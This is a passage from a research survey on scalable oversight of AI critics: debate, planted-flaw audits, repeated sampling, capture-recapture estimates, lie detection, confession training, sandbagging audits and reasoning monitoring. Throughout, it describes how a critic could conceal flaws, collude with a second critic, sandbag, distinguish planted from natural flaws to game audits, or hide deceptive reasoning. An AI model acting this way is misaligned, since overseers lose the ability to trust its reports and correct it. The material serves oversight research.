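But the shifts the proof treats as safe for the debater are tiny. Holland and colleagues show that the debater's chance of winning barely changes if each shift is below 1/(16*d*), where *d* is at least 150 in their protocol, so the largest such shift is about 0.04 percentage points. At that size, Δ²*T* reaches 1 only after about 5.8 million rounds. That many rounds may be realistic for a record of a very long computation, but not for a critique with five comments. A critic that chooses between whole flaws can convey much more with each choice, as the search problem suggests.

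The results prove that a correct verdict and acceptable individual reports don't determine what else a debate conveys, but not that people would be misled. The theorem measures how much the judge's record of the debate reveals about the hidden question, whether or not the judge notices that information or interprets it correctly. The signal in the model is also true, so a judge who understood it would be better informed. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how far a debater moves the judge towards a chosen belief, but they don't analyse this or test whether trained debaters develop hidden objectives.

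In their proposed check, the opponent adds up the debater's errors over a window of recent rounds. Random errors tend to cancel out, while consistent shifts in one direction accumulate. With a window 100 times as long, the check can detect shifts a tenth of the size, but the judge has to do more checking. In their model, an unbiased debater with a correct claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose shifts are large enough to detect wins at most 1 time in 150.

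Holland and colleagues say that this limits only the strategy they studied. For example, a debater might avoid detection by alternating the direction of its shifts in a pattern. The check also wouldn't catch a critic that always reports the login flaw and never the payment flaw, because its reports contain no errors to add up.

In human debates run by Barnes and Christiano, a dishonest debater could similarly make a series of correct claims with a misleading implication. Barnes and Christiano added a question about which answer was better given everything both sides had said in that round, and the honest debater could argue about this instead of disputing a claim. An opposing critic could use the same rule to accept all four comments about minor flaws and dispute only the suggestion that the program is good enough to use. It would still need to know about the serious flaw, or at least have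 good reason to suspect one.

### When both critics want or miss the same thing

The condition most likely to fail is that the second critic really opposes the first. Developers can reward the two critics for opposite verdicts, but both could still share a hidden aim of the kind discussed earlier, one that a security hole in the program would serve. Suppose the second critic gains 1 point if it gets the program rejected, and exposing the hole would set back the hidden aim by an amount the critic values at λ points. It will then expose the hole only if λ is less than 1. Otherwise both critics say nothing about the hole, and the evaluator may take their agreement as good evidence that the program is safe.

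This is a hypothetical case, and training should work against it because a critic that exposes the hole wins the debate. But training can only reinforce exposing the hole if the critic sometimes tries it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore lists guarantees about exploration (how thoroughly training tries out different behaviour) among the conditions that debate would need, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input.

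Critics can also miss the same flaws without any hidden aim. In the earlier example, 300 of the 1,000 answers are flawed. If each critic catches 90% of the flawed answers and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only three. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both will miss the same 30, and the second critic adds nothing. An evaluator who wrongly assumes independence in that case will think an answer has about a 0.4% chance of being flawed when neither critic reports a flaw, but the actual chance is about 4%.

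The theory of debate favors using similar models. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, a reader asked what happens if the prover can locate the flaw and the estimator can't. Irving replied that the approach requires the estimator to have the prover's knowledge. He thought this could hold if the two models were similar and the estimator had access to the prover's reasoning or context, but not if the prover were much stronger or very different. A copy of the generator is therefore the natural choice of opponent, but it is also the model most likely to share the generator's blind spots. A model from another developer may not have those blind spots, but it may lack the knowledge to find what the generator or the first critic is hiding.

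## Can planted flaws, repeated sampling and second critics reveal omissions?

Debate relies on an opponent to reveal hidden flaws. An auditor can instead use what critics write to try to estimate how much a critic leaves out. This doesn't require access to the critic's internal states, so it can be used even on a model that another company runs. But a selective critic can violate the assumptions behind the estimate.

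### Counting the misses

An auditor can plant flaws in some answers, mix them with ordinary answers and count how many of the planted flaws the critic reports. If the critic reports 270 of 300, its estimated recall is 90%. If it reports all 300, it may still miss other flaws of the same kinds. A critic that misses a fraction *p* of such flaws has a (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ chance of reporting all 300, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the critic misses no more than about 1% of them. If the critic misses one of the 300, this limit rises to about 1.6%.

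The limit applies to the whole mix of flaws. If there are ten kinds with 30 examples of each, a perfect score supports a limit of only about 10% for any one kind. Splitting the results by kind can still expose blind spots. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes, 100 of which contained planted bugs. Each model caught about 70% of the security bugs, but four of the five caught none of the performance bugs. One such bug makes a program query a database once for every item in a list instead of once for the whole list.

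The critic should get credit only if it describes the planted flaw, not just for rejecting the answer. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 models whether hardware designs written in Verilog were correct or buggy. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy designs buggy, but gave the right reason for only 41%.

Mistakes in the auditor's own list can also make critics appear to miss flaws. Mahmud's original set included six designs that failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. In an audit with 300 planted flaws, three mistakes of this kind would make a perfect critic appear to miss 1%.

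### Are planted flaws easier to find?

The 1% limit applies to natural flaws only if the critic treats them like planted ones. Mahmud tested this with 12 models on 42 designs. For each design, the models saw one version with a real bug written by a language model and another with a planted bug, made by changing a single operation in the correct code. Together, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). An audit with these planted bugs would have underestimated the miss rate by a factor of about three. Mahmud suggests that a planted change stands out more than a bug in code that a model wrote to look right.

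Kumar and colleagues found a much larger gap, with the best model's F1 score at 0.85 on planted bugs and 0.07 on real ones. But the real changes were also much longer, with a median of 117 lines compared with 5, and the researchers inferred where the real bugs were from the lines developers later changed. Mahmud's comparison is more informative because it used the same designs for both kinds of bug.

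Planted flaws that are too easy to find make any critic look better than it is. A critic with an aim of its own could also recognise planted flaws and treat them differently. If it recognised 99% of them and hid every flaw it believed to be natural, it would report about 297 of 300 planted flaws in the audit and no flaws in ordinary use.

People aren't good at telling planted bugs from natural ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably distinguish its planted bugs from natural ones. These results are weak evidence about models, which may pick up patterns that people don't notice. When McAleese and colleagues trained models to detect tampering with code, larger models did it better.

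An auditor could ask the critic to sort planted flaws from natural ones, but the critic could do this badly on purpose to hide that it can tell them apart. A better test would compare how often it reports each kind. *Tricky²* (2026) is suitable for this because GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model each added a new bug to programs that already contained human mistakes. If a critic reported the added bugs much more often than human bugs of similar difficulty, the auditor would have reason to distrust its score on planted flaws. The auditor would still need a way to judge which bugs are similarly difficult.

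Realistic flaws may not be enough either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a program that generated calculation errors reproduced 95–99% of the errors three models naturally made in multiplication. Training on these synthetic errors still didn't teach models to correct themselves. That result is about training rather than auditing, but it shows that behaviour learned on planted errors may not carry over to natural ones, even when the errors look the same.

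### Flaws that experts have marked

Another option is to use flaws that experts have already found and described. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long solutions for this purpose.

| Dataset | Subject | Material | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medicine | Model-written solutions to questions chosen to be hard for models | 319 |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Science | Correct solutions, and flawed ones written by experts | 396 |
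| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | Correct and flawed solutions written by a model | 190 |
| Python650 | Programming | Model-written arguments for and against proposed programs | 1,296 |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban | Model-written solutions, with an expert judgement of each sentence | 4,843 sentences |

The mixture is useful because a critic that recognises flaws from one source may not recognise those from another. Recchia and colleagues give critics one score for correctly judging whether a solution is flawed and another for identifying the same error as the expert. They point out that most earlier research on overseeing AI systems tested only the verdict, so it couldn't show whether judges had found the real problem.

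Even the second score can miss omissions. For the science and mathematics solutions, Recchia and colleagues check only whether the critic identifies the first error, so a critic that reports this error and leaves out a later one gets full credit. The sentence-by-sentence labels in CELS are better for auditing omissions because they cover every error the experts found. A critic may have seen published datasets in training, however, so an auditor would also want some unpublished flaws.

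### Asking the same critic 300 times

Planted flaws can show how often a critic misses things, but not what it left out of its review of a particular program. Asking the same critic to review that program many times might reveal omissions, because reviews vary partly at random and a critic that usually conceals a flaw may occasionally mention it. If it mentions the flaw in 1% of its reviews, the chance that at least one of 300 reviews mentions it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it mentions the flaw in only 0.1% of reviews, the evaluator needs about 3,000 reviews for the same chance.

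The evaluator doesn't have to know in advance which reviews are honest, as long as they can check each claim. For example, a comment about a security hole can include where it is and how an attacker would use it. Random slips by a generator are much less useful. If a generator puts a hidden security hole in 99% of its programs, an evaluator who can't spot the hole can't identify the safe 1%, because nothing in those programs marks them as safe.

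The best way for a critic to hide a flaw is never to mention it. But training may not make a model this consistent, since mentioning the flaw in one review out of a hundred would hardly affect its score. The argument for repeated sampling assumes that such slips happen, so it fails if a critic never makes them.

False alarms could add a lot of work for the evaluator. If each of the 300 reviews contained four comments, the evaluator would have to check 1,200 comments, although many would be duplicates. In a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, *PRISM* (2026) found that about 3.6% of the flaws reported by one system were invented, compared with 16.2% for another. At those rates, 43 to 194 of the 1,200 comments would be false. However, all the invented flaws in that test were minor, so an evaluator looking for a hidden serious flaw could ignore most of them.

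The evaluator also has to look at rare comments instead of taking a majority vote, which would discard a flaw that appears in only three of 300 reviews. Mahmud sampled three models five times per design and found that voting didn't improve accuracy, because all five votes were the same for 93–94% of the designs. This suggests that most ordinary mistakes are systematic, so a few extra samples won't correct them. A critic might still occasionally mention a flaw it usually omits, but five samples would probably miss this. If it had a 1% chance of mentioning the flaw in each review, it would omit it from all five about 95% of the time.

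An auditor who only needs to know whether the critic hides flaws, not to find them all, can spread the samples across several programs. If the critic mentions a flaw in 1% of its reviews, 20 reviews of one program have about an 18% chance of exposing it. With 20 reviews each of 15 programs that contain such a flaw, the chance of exposing at least one is about 95%.

### When the critic edits its own drafts

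Repeated sampling is much less likely to reveal an omission if the critic can revise its review before the evaluator sees it. Suppose the critic's first draft mentions the hidden flaw 1% of the time, and the critic deletes the comment in 99% of those cases. The flaw then reaches the evaluator in only 0.01% of reviews. The chance that it appears at least once in 300 reviews falls from 95% to about 3%, and the evaluator would need about 30,000 reviews to restore the 95% chance.

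Evaluators should therefore be able to read everything the critic writes, including its reasoning and any drafts discarded by the critic or the developers' own system. For example, the search used with CriticGPT generates 28 candidate critiques and selects one, so an auditor could check the other 27 for flaws that the chosen critique leaves out. But if the critic can decide what to omit without writing anything down, there may be no written record of the omitted flaws.

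A critic that mentions a timing bug in only one of 300 reviews may be concealing it, or may have trouble finding it. The difference hardly matters to someone evaluating that program, since repeated sampling has found a real bug either way, but it matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust the critic's other reviews.

### Estimating the total from two critics

Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch are marked. This method is called capture–recapture, and *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) explains how it applies to two inspectors looking for defects. The estimate requires the number of defects that each inspector found alone and the number that both found.

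Suppose one critic reports 12 real flaws in a program and a second reports 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second critic found half of the first critic's flaws, so its recall appears to be about 50%. If its 10 flaws are half of the total, the program has about 20. The general formula is

estimated total = flaws reported by the first × flaws reported by the second / flaws reported by both.

Together the critics reported 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different flaws, so about four of the estimated 20 remain unreported. This estimate is rough. With five shared flaws instead of six, the formula would give a total of 24, and with seven, about 17.

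The calculation assumes that the critics' misses are independent. If some flaws are easy for both critics and others are hard for both, their reports will overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate will be too low. Flaws that neither critic ever reports don't affect the estimate at all. If the program also had ten timing bugs that both critics avoid, the true total would be 30, but the estimate would still be 20.

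An experiment with a known number of errors shows how far off a capture–recapture estimate can be. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work, which included code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the pieces and reviewed them in new sessions, and GPT-5.4 also reviewed them. Song did not calculate a capture–recapture estimate, but the reported counts are enough to produce one.

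| | Invented example | Song's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the first critic | 12 | 56 |
| Reported by the second critic | 10 | 64 |
| Reported by both | 6 | 35 |
| Reported by at least one | 16 | 85 |
| Estimated total | 20 | 102 |
| Actual total | Unknown | 150 |

By this estimate, the critics missed about 17 errors between them, but they missed 65. Some of these may be scoring mistakes, because Song used a program to match comments to errors and didn't check its accuracy by hand. The table also comes from a single run of each critic. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the formula here would have badly underestimated how many errors the critics missed.

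The estimate can also be too high. If one critic specialises in security and the other in performance, they may find few of the same flaws even though together they cover most of the program. In Song's experiment, Claude did better on code and the models from other developers did better on tutorials.

A dishonest critic could lower the estimate by reporting only flaws that the second critic is sure to find. If both report the same ten obvious flaws, the formula gives 10 × 10 / 10 = 10, which suggests nothing is missing. An auditor could partly guard against this by planting flaws and counting how many both critics miss. This check works even if the critics' misses aren't independent, but it again requires planted flaws to resemble natural ones.

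### Do different models miss the same flaws?

Using a model from another developer as the second critic should make its misses more independent of the first critic's, and Song's results offer some support. When the same model wrote two reviews, both found 52–62% of the errors that either found, compared with 37–46% when Claude was paired with a model from another developer. One review each by Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But this gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better critic. On the 145 errors that allowed a comparison, one review by each model found 82 and two by GPT-5.4 found 76, which wasn't a significant difference.

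Models from different developers make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often. More accurate models also tended to agree more on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for developer.

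*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used a different measure and similarly found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Two-critic audits may therefore not become more reliable as critics improve, because although each critic will miss fewer flaws, the two may have a larger share of their misses in common.

More recent work has found the same pattern in other tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on forecasting events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1–0.3 it gives as typical for human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

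These studies measured wrong answers, not missed flaws. When two critics miss the same flaw, they both say nothing about it rather than give the same wrong answer, so the percentages don't directly apply to omissions. The closest evidence from code review comes from the study by Kumar and colleagues, in which all five models found nothing in 19 of the 150 changes.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader overrated less accurate models because it marked an answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. A critic could similarly approve a bug because it would have written the same code. Monperrus, who wants AI agents to take over most code review, proposes guarding against missed defects by requiring several independent agents to agree on a change before it is merged. Monperrus also acknowledges that a model may fail to flag the kinds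 of security holes that models in its family tend to write.

Requiring the agents to agree before approving a change is better suited to finding omissions than a majority vote, because a single objection can stop the change. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model (90.5%). The vote could not pick out the correct answer when only a few models gave it. An evaluator of code can often do better, because one critic's description of a real bug gives them something to check. However, requiring agreement can't help with a flaw that no critic mentions, and any critic's false alarm can hold up a good change.

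### Can a second critic check the first critic's list?

Having a second critic check the first critique would take less work than reviewing the program again. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) proposed extending this to several levels in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. At the first level, a critic compares two answers to a question and decides on an answer of its own. At the next, another critic does the same with two of those critiques, and so on. They hypothesise that criticising a critique is easier than criticising the original answer, because the earlier critic has already picked out the important steps.

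Wen and colleagues tested critiques of critiques with 32 people and 64 multiple-choice questions on each of five tasks. On high-school mathematics, accuracy was 66% when people answered directly, 83% when they criticised answers and 91% when they criticised critiques. Some of the gain came from the extra work in the later stages. A majority vote of five direct answers, which took about as much effort as criticising critiques, was right 82% of the time. On an English exam, criticising critiques beat a vote of critiques with similar effort by only 0.2 percentage points.

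People also assessed critiques by models that were better than they were at answering the questions. On another English exam, people alone were right 34% of the time. With Qwen2.5-72B's critiques, they reached 72% at the highest level of critique, 4 points above the model's accuracy at the previous stage. One stage earlier, they had done slightly worse than the model.

Models were less successful when they did all the work themselves. When both critiques they received were wrong, the next critic rarely recovered the right answer, a limit that matters for finding omissions. Gemma 2 9B was right 4.8% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 1.6%, compared with 90% and 97% when both critiques were right. These models are small by current standards, but the pattern is what one would expect if they mostly chose between the answers they were given.

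These questions had a fixed set of possible answers, so even a critic that saw two wrong answers knew what the alternatives were. A critique that leaves out a flaw gives the next critic less information about what to look for. In the program with five flaws, the second critic could confirm that all four comments about minor flaws are true and correctly call the critique accurate, but this checking would not lead it to the serious flaw. The second critic, like the evaluator, would have to search the program for flaws to test whether the list is complete.

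Adding more levels doesn't solve the problem, for the same reason. A third critic could check whether the second had verified all four comments properly and still have no reason to look at the code that contains the serious flaw. If every critic searched the program again, each level could catch new flaws, but this would take as much work as several separate reviews.

The programming part of *FindTheFlaws* can test critics of critiques because it pairs arguments about whether a program is correct with expert explanations of the arguments' flaws. One version uses only arguments that reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, which makes it a good test of whether a second critic can detect a false or mistaken complaint. An auditor could adapt the idea to omissions by removing one true comment from a complete critique and checking whether the second critic detects the omission.

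### Requiring a verdict on every item

A checklist gives the second critic or the evaluator something to check. Going through the answer part by part avoids some of the gaps in a checklist of subjects, such as the one based on Farina and colleagues' idea. The CELS dataset takes this approach by requiring the model to label every sentence of a solution correct or flawed. To hide an error in the seventh sentence, a critic would have to make a false statement about that specific sentence by labeling it correct.

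An evaluator can then test the whole critique by checking a random sample of these verdicts. Suppose a critic gives verdicts on 40 functions in a program and falsely calls one of them correct. An evaluator who thoroughly checks 5 functions at random has a 12.5% chance of including that one. This isn't much protection for a single program, but after 23 such reviews the chance of catching the critic at least once is about 95%. However, the evaluator must choose the functions without the critic's help and be able to recognise the flaw when they check the right one.

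Some flaws don't belong to any one item. A program may lack a feature that its users need, or two functions may each work but fail when they run together. In Song's experiment, Claude caught 48% of the factual errors but only 19% of the missing functionality. A checklist can include such flaws only if it also lists what the program is supposed to do. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues for basing the check on an explicit specification, because AI reviewers with similar training may all miss the same defects. But the specification may itself be incomplete.

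Demanding more verdicts will also produce more false alarms. In Mahmud's test, 11 of the 12 models accepted no more than 3.5% of buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of correct ones. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) also found high rates of false rejection, which became severe when the researchers used more elaborate prompts. If a critic had an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct item, it would flag at least one item in about 55% of sound programs with 40 items. An evaluator who got used to dismissing false alarms could also dismiss a real flaw.

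The order of the questions matters. Mahmud's standard format asked for a verdict before a reason. Gemma 4 marked one design correct, but its reason described the design as buggy and performing the wrong logical operation. All 15 contradictions like this disappeared when the models had to give their reasons first and trace the logic step by step. This change raised the accuracy of three models by 11 to 16 percentage points, mainly because they rejected fewer correct designs. For these models, putting the reason first accounted for about 8 points by itself, but asking them to trace the logic after the verdict didn't help.

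A checklist should therefore require the critic to give its reason before its verdict, and allow it to answer "unsure". Without that option, an honest critic has to guess, and some of its guesses will look like attempts to conceal a flaw. But a dishonest critic could answer "unsure" on the item whose flaw it wants to hide, and on enough harmless items that this answer doesn't stand out. Evaluators could limit the number of "unsure" answers, or check those items first. If they later find a flaw in an item that the critic called correct, they will know the critic was wrong, but not whether it had noticed the flaw.

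## Can auditors find out what a critic knew but did not say?

A critique alone can't show whether the critic noticed a flaw it left out. An auditor needs other evidence from the model, which could include its answers to questions, its behavior after extra training, its written reasoning or its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text). In 2022, Saunders and colleagues made an early attempt to compare what a model can detect with what it reports by measuring the critique–discrimination gap.

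### Picking the better of two answers

Detecting flaws and describing them are different tasks, so Saunders and colleagues compared them by how well each helped to pick the better of two answers. A model writes two answers to the same question. It then estimates the probability that each one contains a flaw, and the researchers pick the answer with the lower probability. Separately, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the researchers pick the answer with the less severe flaw. The gap between the two tasks is the quality of the answers picked by flaw detection minus the quality of those picked by critique.

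On one of their measures, picking at random scores 50% and a perfect judge of two answers scores 75%. In an invented example, flaw detection scores 62% and critiques score 58%, so the gap is 4 percentage points.

The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT, a puzzle about finding values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, but negative for adding six-digit numbers and for RACE, a reading-comprehension task. The three tasks other than summarization were artificial, and in them a program that knew the right answers took the place of the person. This partly explains the negative results, because a model can suggest a flaw it rates as unlikely and the program will discard the suggestion if it is wrong, while nothing filters out the flaw detector's mistakes. Writing a critique may also help a model work out whether an answer is flawed.

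With larger models, the gap stayed about the same for summaries and may have shrunk for most of the artificial tasks. When people saw eight critiques of each summary instead of one, the picks improved but still fell short of those made by flaw detection.

A positive gap doesn't show that a model is withholding anything, because the measurement doesn't distinguish a model that can't explain a flaw from one that won't report it. These models learned by imitating people's critiques, so there is little reason to suspect they were unwilling to report flaws.

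A critic that conceals flaws on purpose could also answer the yes-or-no question falsely. If it hid every security hole in both its critiques and its probability estimates, both methods would pick equally bad answers and the gap would be zero. An auditor therefore can't tell from a small gap alone whether a critic reports everything it knows or conceals flaws consistently.

### Reporting beliefs or predicting people

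Like a reward model, the flaw detector learns from people's judgements and can inherit their blind spots. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People would label code containing it as secure.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu described the general problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. Developers want a model to report what it knows, including things that people can't check, but they can train it only on questions that people can answer. On those questions, a model that reports its own beliefs gives the same answers as a model that predicts what a person would conclude. The two models differ only where people are wrong or unsure, and developers have no correct answers to check them against in those cases.

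Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose experts label 1,000 programs as sound or flawed, and wrongly label 30 as sound because they miss a timing bug. A critic that knows about every bug and reports its beliefs will agree with 970 of the labels. A critic that predicts the experts' labels can agree with all 1,000, so training on the labels favours the second critic.

Saunders and colleagues suggest studying a version of this problem with two groups of people. Experts supply the correct answers, while people with less knowledge or time act as evaluators. Researchers can then check whether a method recovers knowledge that the evaluators lack. Success would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the method works for flaws that even the experts can't recognise.

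Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) applied a similar restriction in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*. They tried to make dishonest models honest in five settings without using correct answers or examples of lies from those settings. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had learned to follow encrypted instructions and deny receiving them. An auditor who couldn't decrypt the instructions could not tell that the denial was false, though the model clearly understood them because it followed them. The researchers compare this to a model that knowingly inserts a security hole too subtle for its overseers to find.

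### Asking about a specific flaw

The most obvious way to find out what a critic knows is to ask it. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a lie detector can only judge statements, and that a model can conceal a lot without saying anything false. A question such as "Does this function fail under heavy load?" forces the critic to make a statement that the auditor can test. But the auditor has to suspect that flaw already or work through a long checklist of possible flaws.

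In the five settings that Wang and colleagues used, models gave honest answers 27% of the time on average. Training them on honest answers to unrelated questions raised this to 52%, and a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it further, to 65%. The researchers also quoted statements back to the models and asked whether they were false. Averaged across the settings, a randomly chosen lie scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest statement about 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their best method reached 88%.

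One of the less direct methods was to have the model write the user's next message. When a model had learned to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, these imagined users pointed out wrong solutions 77% of the time. They also called correct solutions wrong 40% of the time, so a single such message would be weak evidence.

Larger models may be better at recognising their own lies. When Hopkins and colleagues simply asked Qwen3-235B whether it had lied, its answers separated lies from honest statements with scores of 98–99% on the same measure. Gemma-3-27B scored between 46% and 80%, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question. Models of every size did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves.

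Training Gemma to recognise lies raised its score from 60% to 95% on the types of lie in its training data, but it scored only 70–75% on other types. When trained on other kinds of lie, it could hardly detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. This is discouraging because a critic that leaves out a flaw it knows about is sandbagging. The trained detectors seem to have learned to recognise particular kinds of lie rather than dishonesty in general. Some of the labels may also have been wrong, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them.

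A model that can recognise lies may still tell them. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which tests separately what a model believes and what it states under pressure, found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A critic that conceals a flaw can deny it when asked, and a more capable critic won't necessarily do so less often.

Honest models can also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) asked the standard version of Llama 3.3 70B about hidden goals and similar misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it. It falsely confessed on 17–27% of the questions. If 10 of 100 critics were concealing flaws and all 10 confessed, but 20% of the other 90 also confessed, 18 of the 28 confessions would be false. An auditor should therefore ask the critic to point to the flaw it left out, so the auditor can check it.

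### Rewarding a model for confessing

Developers could train models to answer such questions more reliably. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trains a model to write a report after each answer, listing what a good answer should have done and whether the model did it. A judge model scores the report only for honesty. A confession doesn't reduce the reward for the original answer, so a model that earns a reward by cheating can earn more by admitting it.

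Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be the easiest way to earn this further reward. Even if false reports fooled the judge half the time, honest ones would earn more if the judge accepted them more often than that. They tested this by asking a model to write sentences of particular lengths for a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting these failures in the answers, but the model's reports became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly all of them. Even this judge could confirm a failure once a report pointed it out.

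In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made models more likely to admit that their actions had caused them to fail an objective. But results on a sandbagging test appeared to get worse. In most of these cases, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't explain that it was trying to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

Confession training may work less well for omissions than for cheating, because a false claim that nothing is missing is hard to disprove. Suppose the judge accepts an honest confession about an omitted flaw 90% of the time, but can find that flaw without help only 5% of the time. A critic that falsely claims its list is complete will then be believed 95% of the time, so it earns more reward than a critic that confesses. Planted flaws could reverse this incentive if the judge knows about them.

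The report's format also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer the report's questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

There is some evidence that learning to confess small things carries over to larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes incorrectly, and then truthfully said whether its answer was correct. They then gave it longer tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book conference visitors only on American Airlines, even though this cost much more.

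The original model never admitted to having a hidden objective. After training, it nearly always did, with an F1 score of 0.98, and it made false confessions in at most 1% of cases. Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. The trained model still pursued the hidden objective about as often as the original.

But these hidden objectives were written in the model's instructions, where it could read them. A critic may instead have learned its aim in training and be less able to describe it. One model in the study by Wang and colleagues had learned a hidden goal this way, and even after honesty training it answered honestly about its goals only 36% of the time. The researchers weren't sure how much the model knew about its own goal, so they couldn't tell the highest score it could achieve.

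### A blind search for hidden ability

An auditor can also train a critic on a few examples of complete critiques and see whether it suddenly improves. If it then reports many more timing bugs, for example, it probably already had most of the ability needed to find them.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this and other methods in a contest between two teams of three or four researchers. The red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that the models still had the ability. The other three performed normally but had harmless quirks, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. The blue team had to work out which models were underperforming, and on which tests, without knowing how many of the five were doing so.

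In the first phase, the blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. The team relied heavily on transcripts and prompts, and the harmless quirks made normal models look suspicious.

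In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test restored the full performance of both underperforming models. The blue team identified the underperforming model it had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. With only five models, the exact score means little, but the result shows that recovering a hidden ability is easier than proving that a model had been hiding it.

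As with repeated sampling, that proof matters mainly to an auditor deciding whether to trust the original critic. The auditor could give the same training to a critic known to be honest. If the suspected critic improved much more, that would be evidence that it had been withholding flaws, though the two critics might also differ in how quickly they learn.

The method has a serious limitation for finding omissions, because the training restored the hidden ability only when the examples came from the test on which the model was underperforming. Similarly, a critic that hides timing bugs might need training on examples of reported timing bugs before it reveals them, and an auditor who doesn't suspect timing bugs wouldn't know to provide those examples. More general honesty training may help a little. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the best combination of honesty training and prompting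 recovered 58% of a password-locked model's performance without any examples from the task.

Taylor and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform in pursuit of a goal. Cooney and colleagues suspect that most of them underperform by reflex, without believing anything that contradicts their answers. A critic that withholds flaws on purpose might adapt to the training and keep withholding them, but nobody in the contest tested this.

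### Reading the critic's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor could search this text for flaws that don't appear in the final critique. Finding one would be strong evidence that the critic had detected the flaw, though the critic might have left it out after concluding that it was harmless. The text can also reveal flaws that the auditor hadn't thought to ask about.

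In the tests by Cooney and colleagues, a model that read another model's reasoning detected its lies well. On models trained to lie, the detector's median balanced accuracy was 0.82. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest statements classified correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. But the researchers had built these models to reason openly about what they were hiding, which gave this detector an unfair advantage.

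Reasoning that doesn't mention a flaw is much weaker evidence that the critic didn't notice it. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 became more lenient when it read about the consequences of its scores, but never mentioned them in its reasoning. Training can also remove useful evidence from a model's reasoning. Kovařík and colleagues describe how an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning learned to hide the signs and kept misbehaving.

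This method may also be getting less reliable. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that in OpenAI's own evaluations in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The system card, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which a model's reasoning contains incriminating information about its misbehaviour. OpenAI tested this both under ordinary conditions and when it encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

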